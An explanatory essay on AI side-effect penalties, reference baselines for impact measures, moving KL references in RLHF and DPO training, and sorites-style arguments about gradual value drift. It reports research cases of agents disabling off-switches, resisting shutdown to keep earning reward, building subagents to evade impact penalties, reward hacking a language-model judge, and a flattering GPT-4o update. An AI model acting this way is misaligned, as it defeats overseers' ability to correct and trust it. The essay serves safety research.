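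The never-acted reference can also give an agent a reason to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another of the 2018 tests, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the never-acted world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step. Once it has its points, the agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

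*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The agent is penalized once, when it picks up the vase. At the next step, the comparison starts from a world where the vase is already safe, so returning it to the belt doesn't reduce the penalty. The agent isn't penalized for rain or hungry customers either, because they occur whether or not it acts.

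Turner and colleagues also argue more generally that each reference rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. For the starting state, the assumption is that the world already suits them. For inaction, it is that processes already under way will make the world suit them. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to the agent. If farmers have planted crops that depend on the higher water, perhaps nobody still wants the reservoir at its original level. This is a serious argument for letting the reference move, and it is strongest over long periods, when drift is also greatest.

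### What the gridworlds tested

Both groups also needed a measure of difference. An early candidate was how hard it would be to return to the reference state, but this gives the maximum charge for any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts lost options instead. The reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) of state *y* from state *x* is 1 if they are the same state, 0 if there is no route, and usually smaller the longer the route is. The measure is the average over all states *y* of

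max(*R*(reference; *y*) − *R*(current; *y*), 0).

An agent that pushes a box into a corner can no longer reach any future in which the box is somewhere else, so it receives a larger penalty than an agent that pushes the box aside.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, works with goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to earn on the *i*-th of them after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty, before scaling, is the sum over all of them of

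|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to earn a set of auxiliary rewards. If it penalized only losses, an agent facing shutdown could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

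They tested the method in five gridworlds, simple simulations on a small board. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five. When they replaced its stepwise baseline with the never-acted state, the agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet already on its way to a person and disabled its off-switch. Relative reachability, which at that time used the never-acted state, failed the vase and off-switch tests. Krakovna and colleagues then adopted a stepwise baseline too, and found that it prevented both interference and offsetting with every measure of difference they tried. One form of relative reachability also passed with the never-acted state. It penalized only irreversible changes, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to avoid by putting it back.

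These experiments explain why the stepwise baseline became the usual choice, but they provide little evidence about accumulation. Turner and colleagues ended every episode after at most 20 steps, and each of their gridworlds had one harmful event to avoid, such as trapping a crate in a corner. Harm did not build up from many individually harmless steps in any of them.

### Inaction rollouts

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses any effect that takes time. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, little has changed one step later because the vase is still in the air. When the vase hits the ground, the agent's latest action makes no difference because the vase would have broken whatever the agent did at that step.

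Inaction rollouts correct this by using a model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the stepwise baseline. The vase breaks in the first forecast but not in the second, where the agent never let go, so the penalty applies as soon as the agent drops it. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later step, which leaves out anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and weight a difference *k* steps ahead by (1 − *γ*)*γ*ᵏ, where *γ* is a number below 1. A permanent effect that begins after *k* steps therefore counts for *γ*ᵏ of its full size. If *γ* is 0.99, an effect that begins 500 steps later counts for less than 1 per cent.

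Rollouts don't change the result in the reservoir example, because the same rain falls in both forecasts and they stay exactly 1 unit apart however far ahead they run. With rollouts, the measure covers the later consequences of the latest action, but the reference still includes earlier actions.

Comparing the two forecasts is sometimes enough to catch an accumulating harm at the last moment. Suppose an agent fells one tree a day in a wood, and a colony of birds will leave once 100 trees are gone. On each of the first 99 days, the forecasts with and without that day's felling differ by one tree. On the hundredth they differ by a tree and a colony, so with a good model the penalty would be large. But if a few birds leave with every tree, the agent incurs the same small penalty each day while the wood empties.

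Krakovna and colleagues found another gap in 2020. An agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent receives the penalty as soon as it opens the door. It opens the door anyway because the task is worth more than the penalty. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, and closing the door would not cancel the penalty, so the agent leaves it open. An agent that has accelerated a car towards a red light is in the same position, because it received the penalty for the likely accident when it sped up, and braking would now count as a new change. If the reference is instead the state in which the agent never acted, the door is shut and the vase is whole, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the reference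 from the beginning of the task.

### Krakovna's tradeoff

Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, because the agent undoes something it did earlier. Krakovna describes the resulting tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding bad offsetting. The inaction baseline encourages the agent both to close the door and to put the vase back on the belt, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

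Krakovna's solution is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted, and to use the task reward to keep the agent from undoing its work. The designer would reward the agent at every step while the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it. The agent would then lose more reward by putting the vase back than it would save in penalties.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans make three objections in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no finished state, because they bring in reward along the way. Third, an agent that earns reward for as long as the vase is intact has a new reason to resist being turned off. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field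 needs a new baseline. The second objection matters most for drift, since an agent that manages a reservoir or a hospital is never finished.

For tasks that give rewards only occasionally, Krakovna suggested restarting the comparison with inaction whenever the agent earns a reward. This would protect the vase, but the reference point would move with each reward. In the reservoir, an agent that earned a reward at every fifth step would never exceed the cap of 5.

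The 2020 method did well in small tests that compared the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had never acted. It rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that inaction would also have left possible. When calculated exactly, it avoided interference and side effects in all four gridworlds where the researchers could run it. A fifth gridworld, a puzzle with three boxes, was too large for exact calculation, so they used a neural-network approximation, which caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

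### Agents that hand over the work

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. An agent could build a second agent, or subagent, and then do nothing itself forever. Under the stepwise baseline, its penalty would be zero from then on, because its actual behaviour and the reference behaviour would be identical. The subagent could then pursue the original goal without penalty.

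Even a simple pump can serve as the subagent. Suppose the agent in the reservoir example installs a pump that adds 1 unit per step, and then stops acting. After 20 more steps, the never-acted reference gives a change of 20, while the simple stepwise measure gives 0. Armstrong pointed out that the never-acted reference avoids this failure because its definition does not depend on what the agent does. A penalty on features of the world, such as the water level, is the same whether the agent or its pump changed them. A penalty on the agent's own abilities is easier to evade, because an independent subagent's abilities do not count as the agent's.

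Krakovna replied that this was another case of delayed effects. With rollouts, the forecast from when the subagent is built includes a running pump and the reference forecast does not, so the agent is penalized for the difference. Designers could also choose auxiliary goals that any active subagent would affect. Armstrong answered that the agent would then be measured against a never-acted reference starting from when it built the subagent, and that a restriction on gaining power would become a weaker restriction on what the subagent actually did. Building one might still incur a smaller penalty than any other useful action. Krakovna agreed that switching references could benefit the agent, because rollouts can repeatedly penalize routine corrections, such as turning a steering wheel to stay on a winding road.

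In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong described a more devious subagent. The forecasts assume that the agent will follow a set policy, such as doing nothing. The subagent is programmed to behave well if the agent follows that policy. But the agent uses some trivial action to signal that it is departing from the policy, which leaves the subagent almost unrestricted. A commenter doubted that a subagent could satisfy every goal and every forecast length this way unless it did nothing. Armstrong replied that it could if the signal came early enough.

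This last scheme requires an agent that understands its own penalty very well, and the case for it is purely theoretical. The pump is more worrying for drift because it requires no cunning. Rollouts apply the whole penalty to the decision to install the pump, so the penalty's accuracy depends on the forecast made at that time. If the pump later does more than the model predicted, the stepwise measure cannot penalize the agent for the difference.

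In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong argued that impact penalties can put an agent in conflict with its future self, so that it gives up reward now to restrict its own later choices. He attributed this to penalties that depend on what the agent could achieve if it tried, as attainable utility does, rather than to resetting the baseline at each step.

### What doing nothing means

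Two of the four baselines share the weakness of needing a definition of inaction. Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot, but for a car on a winding road it means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a stepwise baseline would then let the agent spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. The baseline in which the agent never acted can have the same problem because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

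Other people's driving is an equally awkward case. Stepwise inaction compares it with a road full of drivers who have just fallen asleep at the wheel, so everyone who drives normally has an enormous effect on us. If we compare it with a world where the other drivers never set out, the roads are empty, and every car counts as an obstacle to our driving as fast as we like. Most people would instead compare a driver's behaviour with what they expected, and would notice only a driver who did fall asleep. This fits ordinary speech better than either kind of inaction, but expectations change with experience, so this baseline also moves.

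The longer an agent runs, the harder the never-acted state is to use. Many real systems are chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones. Lindner and colleagues observe that almost any action by an agent could change the weather, and a measure that includes the weather would then heavily penalize almost any action. A coarser description of the world helps, but the weather affects coarse features as well. If an AI system had run a hospital for ten years, a designer could only roughly estimate what the hospital would be like without it. The starting state needs no estimate because somebody can record it.

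Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely kept the stepwise comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has agents imagine the consequences of an action before taking it. It uses stepwise inaction as the baseline so that the agent is penalized only once for each action and not at all for inaction. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalize language-model agents for departing from a cautious default at each step, and adjust the penalty's strength as bad outcomes occur.

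*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects in order to price an agent's risks. An action has a side effect if, compared with a null action, it changes designated things such as financial ledgers or legal commitments, and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse the change. A contract specifies the null action in advance, so the operator cannot pick a convenient default after seeing the price. But the comparison still starts from the agent's current history, so the reference moves as that history grows, even though the rule for choosing it is fixed.

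Another recent paper, *Can You Undo It?* (2026), classifies agents' calls to software tools by reversibility and cites relative reachability as a precedent. This helps catch a single destructive command, but it is less informative about a long series of edits that were each easy to undo when they were made and that other people have since built on.

### Can one reference meet every demand?

Measuring change from the previous state gives the agent a reason to close the door, because a broken vase would be a change from the moment before. For the same reason, it would lead the agent to take the sushi before someone eats it. A running agent would also count its own shutdown as a large change and have a reason to avoid it.

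A cleverer definition of inaction would not resolve the conflict between the never-acted state and the stepwise baseline. With both the vase on the belt and the open door, the agent has changed what will happen by default, but people want it to preserve the first change and reverse the second. That preference depends on what they wanted from the task, and comparing two states of the world does not reveal this. Someone has to supply that information, through the task reward or in some other way, although side-effect penalties were meant to spare designers from specifying such things in detail. The baseline also does not provide a standard of what is good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to evaluate performance.

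Accumulation makes it harder to choose a baseline. The stepwise baseline protects the agent's good work by including all its past work in the reference. For the same reason, the reservoir can rise by 30 units while the measured change stays at 1. The gridworld results favour the stepwise baseline for judging one action in a short task. Over thousands of tasks, only the two fixed references would show how far the world had moved, but each has faults that make it a poor guide to the next action. A designer could, however, use a stepwise measure to choose actions and a fixed one to track the total.

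## What happens when a model's training reference is moved

People who train language models also choose between fixed and moving references, and they can compare the two by running the same training both ways. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which involves three models. The policy is the model being trained. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then serves as the proxy by scoring the policy's answers. The KL penalty measures how far the policy diverges from the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the policy from just before this stage of training.

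The reward model usually learns from answers that the original policy wrote, so it is most reliable on answers like those. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training nearly always raises the reward model's scores, but by human standards the answers improve only for a while and then often get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. Measuring it takes many human judgments, so experimenters often replace people with a "gold" model, usually much larger than the reward model, and treat its preferences as the true ones.

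### Resetting the reference every 200 steps

Ackermann and colleagues, who derived the optimum for repeated rounds of training, also tested moving references on a standard task, summarizing Reddit posts. They fine-tuned each policy on example summaries and used it to generate pairs of new ones. A gold model with 8 billion parameters selected the better summary in each of about 278,000 pairs, and the researchers trained the reward model on those choices. They then trained the policy against the reward model, with a KL penalty relative to a reference policy. They kept the reference fixed in some runs and replaced it with a copy of the current policy every 200 steps in others. They call each replacement a reference reset.

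Afterwards, the gold model compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
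| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped considerably in three cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one with a fixed reference. The researchers tuned the penalty strength separately for each method, and for the Pythia models they tried 0.2 to 0.4 with resets but only 0.03 to 0.10 without. The runs with resets therefore had a much stronger penalty, but it pulled the policy towards a more recent version of itself.

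In theory, *k* blocks of training with penalty *β* have the same optimum as a single run with penalty *β*/*k*, so resets might only have the effect of weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues checked this by comparing resets at *β* = 0.3 with a fixed reference at *β* = 0.06. The two optima should coincide after five blocks, at step 1,000. At step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. None of the other fixed penalties they tried matched the resets either.

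Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty on a schedule, to *β*/2 in the second block, *β*/3 in the third, and so on. In every block, this schedule has the same optimum as resets, provided that each earlier block reached its optimum. The schedule did better than a constant penalty but not as well as resets. They think this is because a reset keeps the policy close to the good region reached in the previous block, while a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model does not.

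### Why the smaller steps ended in a better place

Many policies can earn about the same proxy reward, but some are actually better than others. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead to "flat" optima, where small changes to the policy barely affect its reward, and that the reward model tends to be more accurate there.

Suppose two nearly identical answers receive very different scores. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, the reward model must be wrong about how they compare. A policy at a sharp peak in the proxy is likely to produce many such pairs. The researchers prove that the reward model's excess error in predicting preferences is at least

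2 × (σ(*K*) − σ(*Lδ*))² × *P*.

Here *P* is the probability that two of the policy's answers are within a distance *δ* of each other but differ in score by more than *K*. The constant *L* limits how quickly true quality can change with distance, and *K* must be larger than *Lδ*. The function σ converts a difference in score into the probability of preferring one answer to the other. The more often the policy produces these pairs, the larger the reward model's error must be.

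Measurements of the smaller Pythia model fit this account. At the start of each block, the reward rose quickly and the gradient, which measures how steeply reward changes with the model's parameters, became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the largest drop in reward across 32 small random changes to the policy's parameters. The reward model's error on the policy's current answers also fell, so the next block began with a more accurate proxy.

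In runs of 1,500 steps, longer intervals between resets gave better results, although intervals of 400 steps took too much computing to be practical. The policy seems to benefit from continuing to train against the same reference after its reward has stopped rising.

The theory assumes that answers vary continuously and that their similarity can be measured sensibly, and neither assumption is straightforward for text. It also covers only errors that appear as sharp peaks. A reward model can be wrong by about the same amount over a wide region, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that favouring flat optima could then cause reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in its reward. This limitation is serious for human values because a proxy that omits something people care about may be wrong in the same way about many similar outcomes.

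Resets were also less successful on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. With resets, the smallest model won 17.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with 16.9 per cent with a fixed reference. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model the figures were 27.1 and 27.6 per cent, and for a 3-billion-parameter model they were 49.2 and 52.8 per cent. A method that penalized large gradients directly, with no KL penalty, did best at all three sizes.

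The researchers then repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, for a total of three runs. Resets beat the fixed reference only in the run with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4 to 38.5 per cent. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that moving the reference helps most when the reward model is accurate.

### A judge with an answer for everything

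The summarization results are the best evidence here that many small steps can lead to a better outcome than a single long one with the same theoretical optimum. The experimenters could also judge both routes against a single true target, which nostalgebraist's argument for caution did not have. That target was the gold model, because the experimenters decided to treat it as one.

For the same reason, the experiment cannot show what happens outside the settled range. The gold model stays the same throughout training and scores every summary, however strange, and there is no second gold model to compare it with. The results therefore concern how well a policy can meet a definite standard when trained on an imperfect proxy. A closer test would use several gold models that agree about the original policy's answers, and record how soon their scores diverge during training, with and without resets.

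Human judges are also less dependable than a frozen model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. When a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this incredibly powerful. Lambert explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to supportiveness over accuracy. A gold model trained on the same data might have given that reply a high score.

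### Moving the reference without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. It uses a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a reference model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced trust-region DPO, a version in which the reference model moves during training.

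Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the reference for a different reason. During ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers usually both fall, so unrated answers become more likely. They suggest that this becomes hard to reverse because the curvature of the training objective shrinks as the model moves away from its reference. Updating the reference restores the curvature. In a small artificial problem, it also reduced the probability of answers outside the training data, which ordinary DPO had increased.

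They tried two kinds of update. A hard update copies the policy into the reference at intervals, such as every 512 steps. A soft update blends some of the policy's parameters into the reference at every step. With the 60 per cent blend they often used, the original model's share of the reference falls to about 1 per cent after five steps, so the soft update is less conservative than it sounds.

Both kinds of update gave large gains on a general test of chat ability judged by GPT-4. Adjusted for answer length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate was 18.2 per cent with ordinary DPO, 27.3 per cent with soft updates and 27.7 per cent with hard updates. Results on narrower tasks were less consistent. In one summarization test, a model with soft updates won 40 per cent of comparisons against its fixed-reference counterpart and lost 47.8 per cent.

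Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how far the models had moved. Close to the starting model, the two methods produced answers of similar quality. Further away, the fixed-reference models deteriorated sooner, while those with moving references reached a higher peak. Weakening the penalty alone did not produce the same gains. The better answers came with more total drift, which the researchers accept, arguing that leaving the original model does no harm if the metrics improve. That is reasonable for summaries, but it makes the metrics the only check on drift, and here they were mostly GPT-4's ratings.

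Trust-region DPO made little difference when Ackermann and colleagues tried it on their own summarization task. The smaller Pythia model's win rate fell from 45.9 to 45.5 per cent, and the larger Qwen model's rose from 71.6 to 73.4. They suspect that DPO has no sharp peaks to avoid because it has no separate reward model. They also point out that the fall in both answers' probabilities does not occur in their kind of reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from new answers it generates. Moving the reference may therefore help for different reasons in the two methods, so success with one is weak evidence that it will help with the other.

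### Resets in long training runs

Ackermann and colleagues credit reference resets to *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on training a reasoning model for longer. With a fixed reference, the penalty grows as the model changes, until it outweighs the reward and progress stalls. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe such training at NVIDIA in detail in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions, and used programs to check the answers.

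The team trained the model in eight successive runs. Near the end of the first, scores on test problems fell, sharply in programming. The team reset the reference and continued with the same settings, and scores began to improve again. It reset the reference again later, when progress levelled off. Overall, the model gained 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles, though some of the logic puzzle gain came from learning to present answers in the required format.

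It is hard to tell how much of this came from moving the reference, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, the record of recent updates that the training algorithm uses to set the next one. The team also sometimes changed the data, the reward or the permitted length of answers between runs. In the third run, for instance, the model started repeating its answers without stopping, so the team added a penalty for answers that did not end properly. The progress depended partly on people noticing such problems and changing the target.

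Moving the reference is now an ordinary engineering choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the fixed reference "stale" and presents trust-region DPO as the remedy. Even the safety training method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the original fine-tuned model as its reference only in the first round, and the previous round's model after that.

Resetting the reference also removes a warning sign. Lambert notes that researchers watch KL divergence during training because a very large value can mean the model is broken. Liu and colleagues sometimes reset the reference after a sudden jump in KL, which returns the reading to roughly zero even though the model has not moved back towards where it began. Developers can keep this information by continuing to record the divergence from the original model, even if they no longer penalize it.

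### Refreshing the reward model

In all the reinforcement learning experiments above, the source of reward stayed largely the same while the policy changed. Developers can instead retrain the reward model on new preferences about the policy's latest answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a gold model in place of people.

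Refreshing the reward model helped a good deal. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained. The best results came from training each new reward model on the preferences from every round so far. New data extended the region where the reward model was reliable, but in each round its scores still became less like the gold model's as the policy moved beyond the answers both models had scored.

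Results also depended on whether Wolf and colleagues started each round from the original model, the latest policy, or a blend of earlier policies. Returning to the original was the most reliable, although it limited how much later rounds could build on earlier ones. When they continued from the latest policy, they also measured the KL penalty from that policy, and this version did worst. It over-optimized in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A version that chose its preference data the same way but restarted from the original model improved every round.

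In theory, a corrected reward can reverse drift, but the policy in this experiment had become less varied during the long training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the policy still produces, so a better reward model helps little if the better answers have almost disappeared. Blending with earlier policies allowed steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

This result looks very different from the success of reference resets on summarization, but the studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, including round length and penalty strength. A plausible explanation is that moving the reference preserves whatever the last round produced. The next round starts with an advantage if the last one ended where the proxy was accurate, but if the last one ended in over-optimization, the penalty now pulls the policy towards the damaged version.

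Wolf and colleagues also tried scoring each answer by the lowest score that any round's reward model gave it, which resembles the pessimistic rule for combining different readings of human values. This worked much better with larger reward models, which were individually better at scoring answers, and by the fourth round it came close to the results from pooling all the data.

### Training with no reference at all

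Many recent reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 as examples, and Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, while noting that Kimi K2 kept the penalty. According to Lambert, developers removed it because training runs have become longer, so they want the model to explore further from where it began, and because rewards based on checking answers directly are less prone to over-optimization than reward models.

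In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues on school mathematics problems, the effect of a penalty depended on how answers were rewarded. When a program checked the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9 per cent accuracy without the penalty and 72.4 per cent with it, while the penalty reduced a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent. When another language model judged the answers, training without the penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent, while training with it raised accuracy to 55.5 per cent. In the smaller model's run without the penalty, the researchers saw answers full of extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which earned high scores from the judge.

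Removing the penalty is therefore fairly safe for task accuracy when a program can recognise a correct answer. No such program exists for judgments about what people value, which are more like the case with the language-model judge. Protections other than a fixed reference are possible, however. Penalizing large gradients raised the larger model's accuracy under that judge to 67.8 per cent without limiting how far the model could move from the original.

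Reinforcement learning also tends to keep a model fairly close to its starting point without an explicit penalty. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) that compared reinforcement learning with training on example answers. Among the many ways to do well at a new task, reinforcement learning favoured those with a lower KL divergence from the original model, because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Models trained this way also lost less of their ability at earlier tasks. Divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much models forgot.

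This tendency makes drift smaller for a given improvement but does not limit the total. Drift is linked to forgetting when it is measured from the original model. A developer who measured only from the latest reset could find little drift after every block while the model steadily lost what it had known at the start.

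## Why every step can be acceptable and the whole path not

People who approve an optimizer's changes one at a time can lose track of the total, however carefully they examine each change, just as a developer can by measuring only from the latest reset. The argument that this could take the world beyond the settled range has four premises:

1. Each step is acceptable to people, given the state it starts from.
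2. People judge each step against the current state, not the original one.
3. The steps share a direction.
4. Human judgments are settled only within a limited range.

Therefore, a sequence of acceptable steps can leave the settled range.

Small steps can add up to a world outside the range that human values cover, but they don't always. Steps that shrink quickly never get far, even if they all point the same way. If the first step is 1 unit long and each later step is half as long as the one before, the total never reaches 2 units. So anyone who predicts that a particular sequence will leave the range must also show that its steps add up to more than the range allows.

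People have memories and records, so they can compare the present with the start, but the comparison may not help them decide what to do next. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes passing a doughnut shop on the way to the train. One doughnut would be a pleasure and would make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank account, however many he has eaten before. He also knows that a doughnut on every trip would be bad for him. The two beliefs are consistent, and it is unclear how the second should affect his decision about today's doughnut. Similarly, people can know that the total change is becoming too large and still find no fault with the next step.

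The steps share a direction if the optimizer keeps choosing them with the same proxy. The main objection is that people push back as unwelcome changes accumulate, which can slow or reverse the drift. But they can do this only while they have the power to block or undo the steps, and some steps reduce that power.

Human values cover a limited range of situations, and the edge of that range is gradual. No single step seems to cross it, so even alert people may not notice when they reach it.

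### Close enough, many times over

The relation "close enough to" is not transitive, which means that A can be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C. Suppose "close enough" means within 1 metre. If three posts stand in a row 1 metre apart, each is close enough to the next, but the end posts are 2 metres apart. Similarly, a rule that permits any state close enough to the current one can lead, after enough steps, to a state far from the original.

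The posts become a paradox only when people also believe that a tiny difference can never decide whether a word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides in the fourth century BC and its name to the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It seems to follow that a million grains do not make a heap either. By the same reasoning, if human judgments are settled today and one small change can never unsettle them, they will be settled in every world that a series of small changes can produce.

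The same reasoning works backwards. If we start from a world so strange that our judgments about it are unsettled, and undo one small change at a time, we can "prove" that our judgments about today's world are unsettled too. So a slippery-slope argument that relies only on neighbouring steps being similar proves nothing. Some small change must matter, or many must matter slightly, and theories of vagueness disagree about how.

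On the epistemic theory, "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. There is a last settled point, but people could not know that it was settled. In the philosopher Timothy Williamson's version, a person can know that a vague word applies to one case only if it also applies to the cases right next to it, so nobody can know that it applies to the last case before the boundary.

Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them. Each precise meaning of "settled" has a last settled point, so it is true that a last settled point exists, but no particular point is the last one on every meaning. The settled range has a very similar structure, with reasonable readings of human values in place of acceptable precise meanings. Both have the same weakness, because "reasonable" is as vague as "acceptable".

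Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees. Suppose that "judgments are settled here" goes evenly from completely true to completely false over 1,000 steps. On a standard version of the theory, it is then 99.9 per cent true, for any given step, that if judgments are settled before it, they are settled after it. Each step makes the original statement slightly less true, and no single step takes judgments from settled to unsettled.

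Contextualists think the boundary shifts with the situation of the person judging. Hans Kamp argued that each claim of the form "if this is settled, so is the next" is true in the context where someone considers it, although the general claim is false. Diana Raffman predicted that when people classifying a series of patches one at a time switch from "blue" to "not blue", they also become disposed to reclassify several patches they had just called blue. Critics object that this explains how speakers behave but does not resolve the logical paradox. That matters less here, because people who approve an optimizer's steps are also classifying a series one item at a time. If Raffman is right, by the time they reject a step they will also regret several they approved, so stopping there will not be enough.

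A boundary can guide action even if nobody can locate it. If the edge lies somewhere between steps 300 and 600, people can stop at 250. That number is arbitrary, as a voting age of 18 is, but it is well short of the edge on all of these theories. Stopping there means giving up whatever benefits the next 50 or more steps would safely have brought, and refusing step 251 when nothing seems wrong with it.

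### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a case in which every step seems clearly worth taking. A person agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has settings numbered from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increases are so small that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out any settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He must then either stay there or advance by one setting, for which he receives $10,000. He may never go back.

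At every setting, he prefers the next one, because it feels the same and he will be $10,000 richer. But at 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would gladly return the whole $10 million to be at 0 again. His preferences form a loop, and following them one week at a time leads him to an outcome he regrets. There is also no identifiable first setting that he likes less than 0. White points out that the pain at any one moment need not be extreme, since he will have it for the rest of his life.

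Some philosophers deny that these preferences are rational. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2016) argues that if 100 increments together do more harm than the money does good, then the average increment does too, so at least one of them is not worth taking. Let *V*(*n*) be the value of ending at setting *n*. The difference *V*(1000) − *V*(0) is the sum of the changes in value at all the steps, so if it is negative, at least one of the changes must be negative.

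*Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson 2024) explains how this could happen. Each extra $10,000 matters less as the person gets richer, while the pain keeps growing, so there is a best setting beyond which every advance makes him worse off. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution.

Suppose that *n* payments are worth 10√*n* to him and that the pain at setting *n* subtracts *n*/2. The best setting is 100, where the arrangement is worth 100 − 50 = 50. It is worth nothing at 400 and about −184 at 1,000. The first mistake is the move from 100 to 101, but it leaves him worse off by only about 0.001, one part in 40,000 of what he has gained. No single step on the way to 400 makes him worse off by more than 0.25. If this analysis is correct, not every step is acceptable. But the argument for drift still works if every step is close enough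 to acceptable for people to approve it.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued that the self-torturer could detect the difference between neighbouring settings by repeatedly describing how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent. If he cares about pain, he should treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that he may care only about how he feels now. They also describe a smoker for whom better measurement would not help. Each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, smoking 20 a day for 27 years would bring the total risk to about 86 per cent. The smoker thinks each cigarette is worth its risk but a lifetime of them is not. A defender of standard choice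 theory can say that one of these preferences must be wrong, but cannot say at which cigarette the mistake begins.

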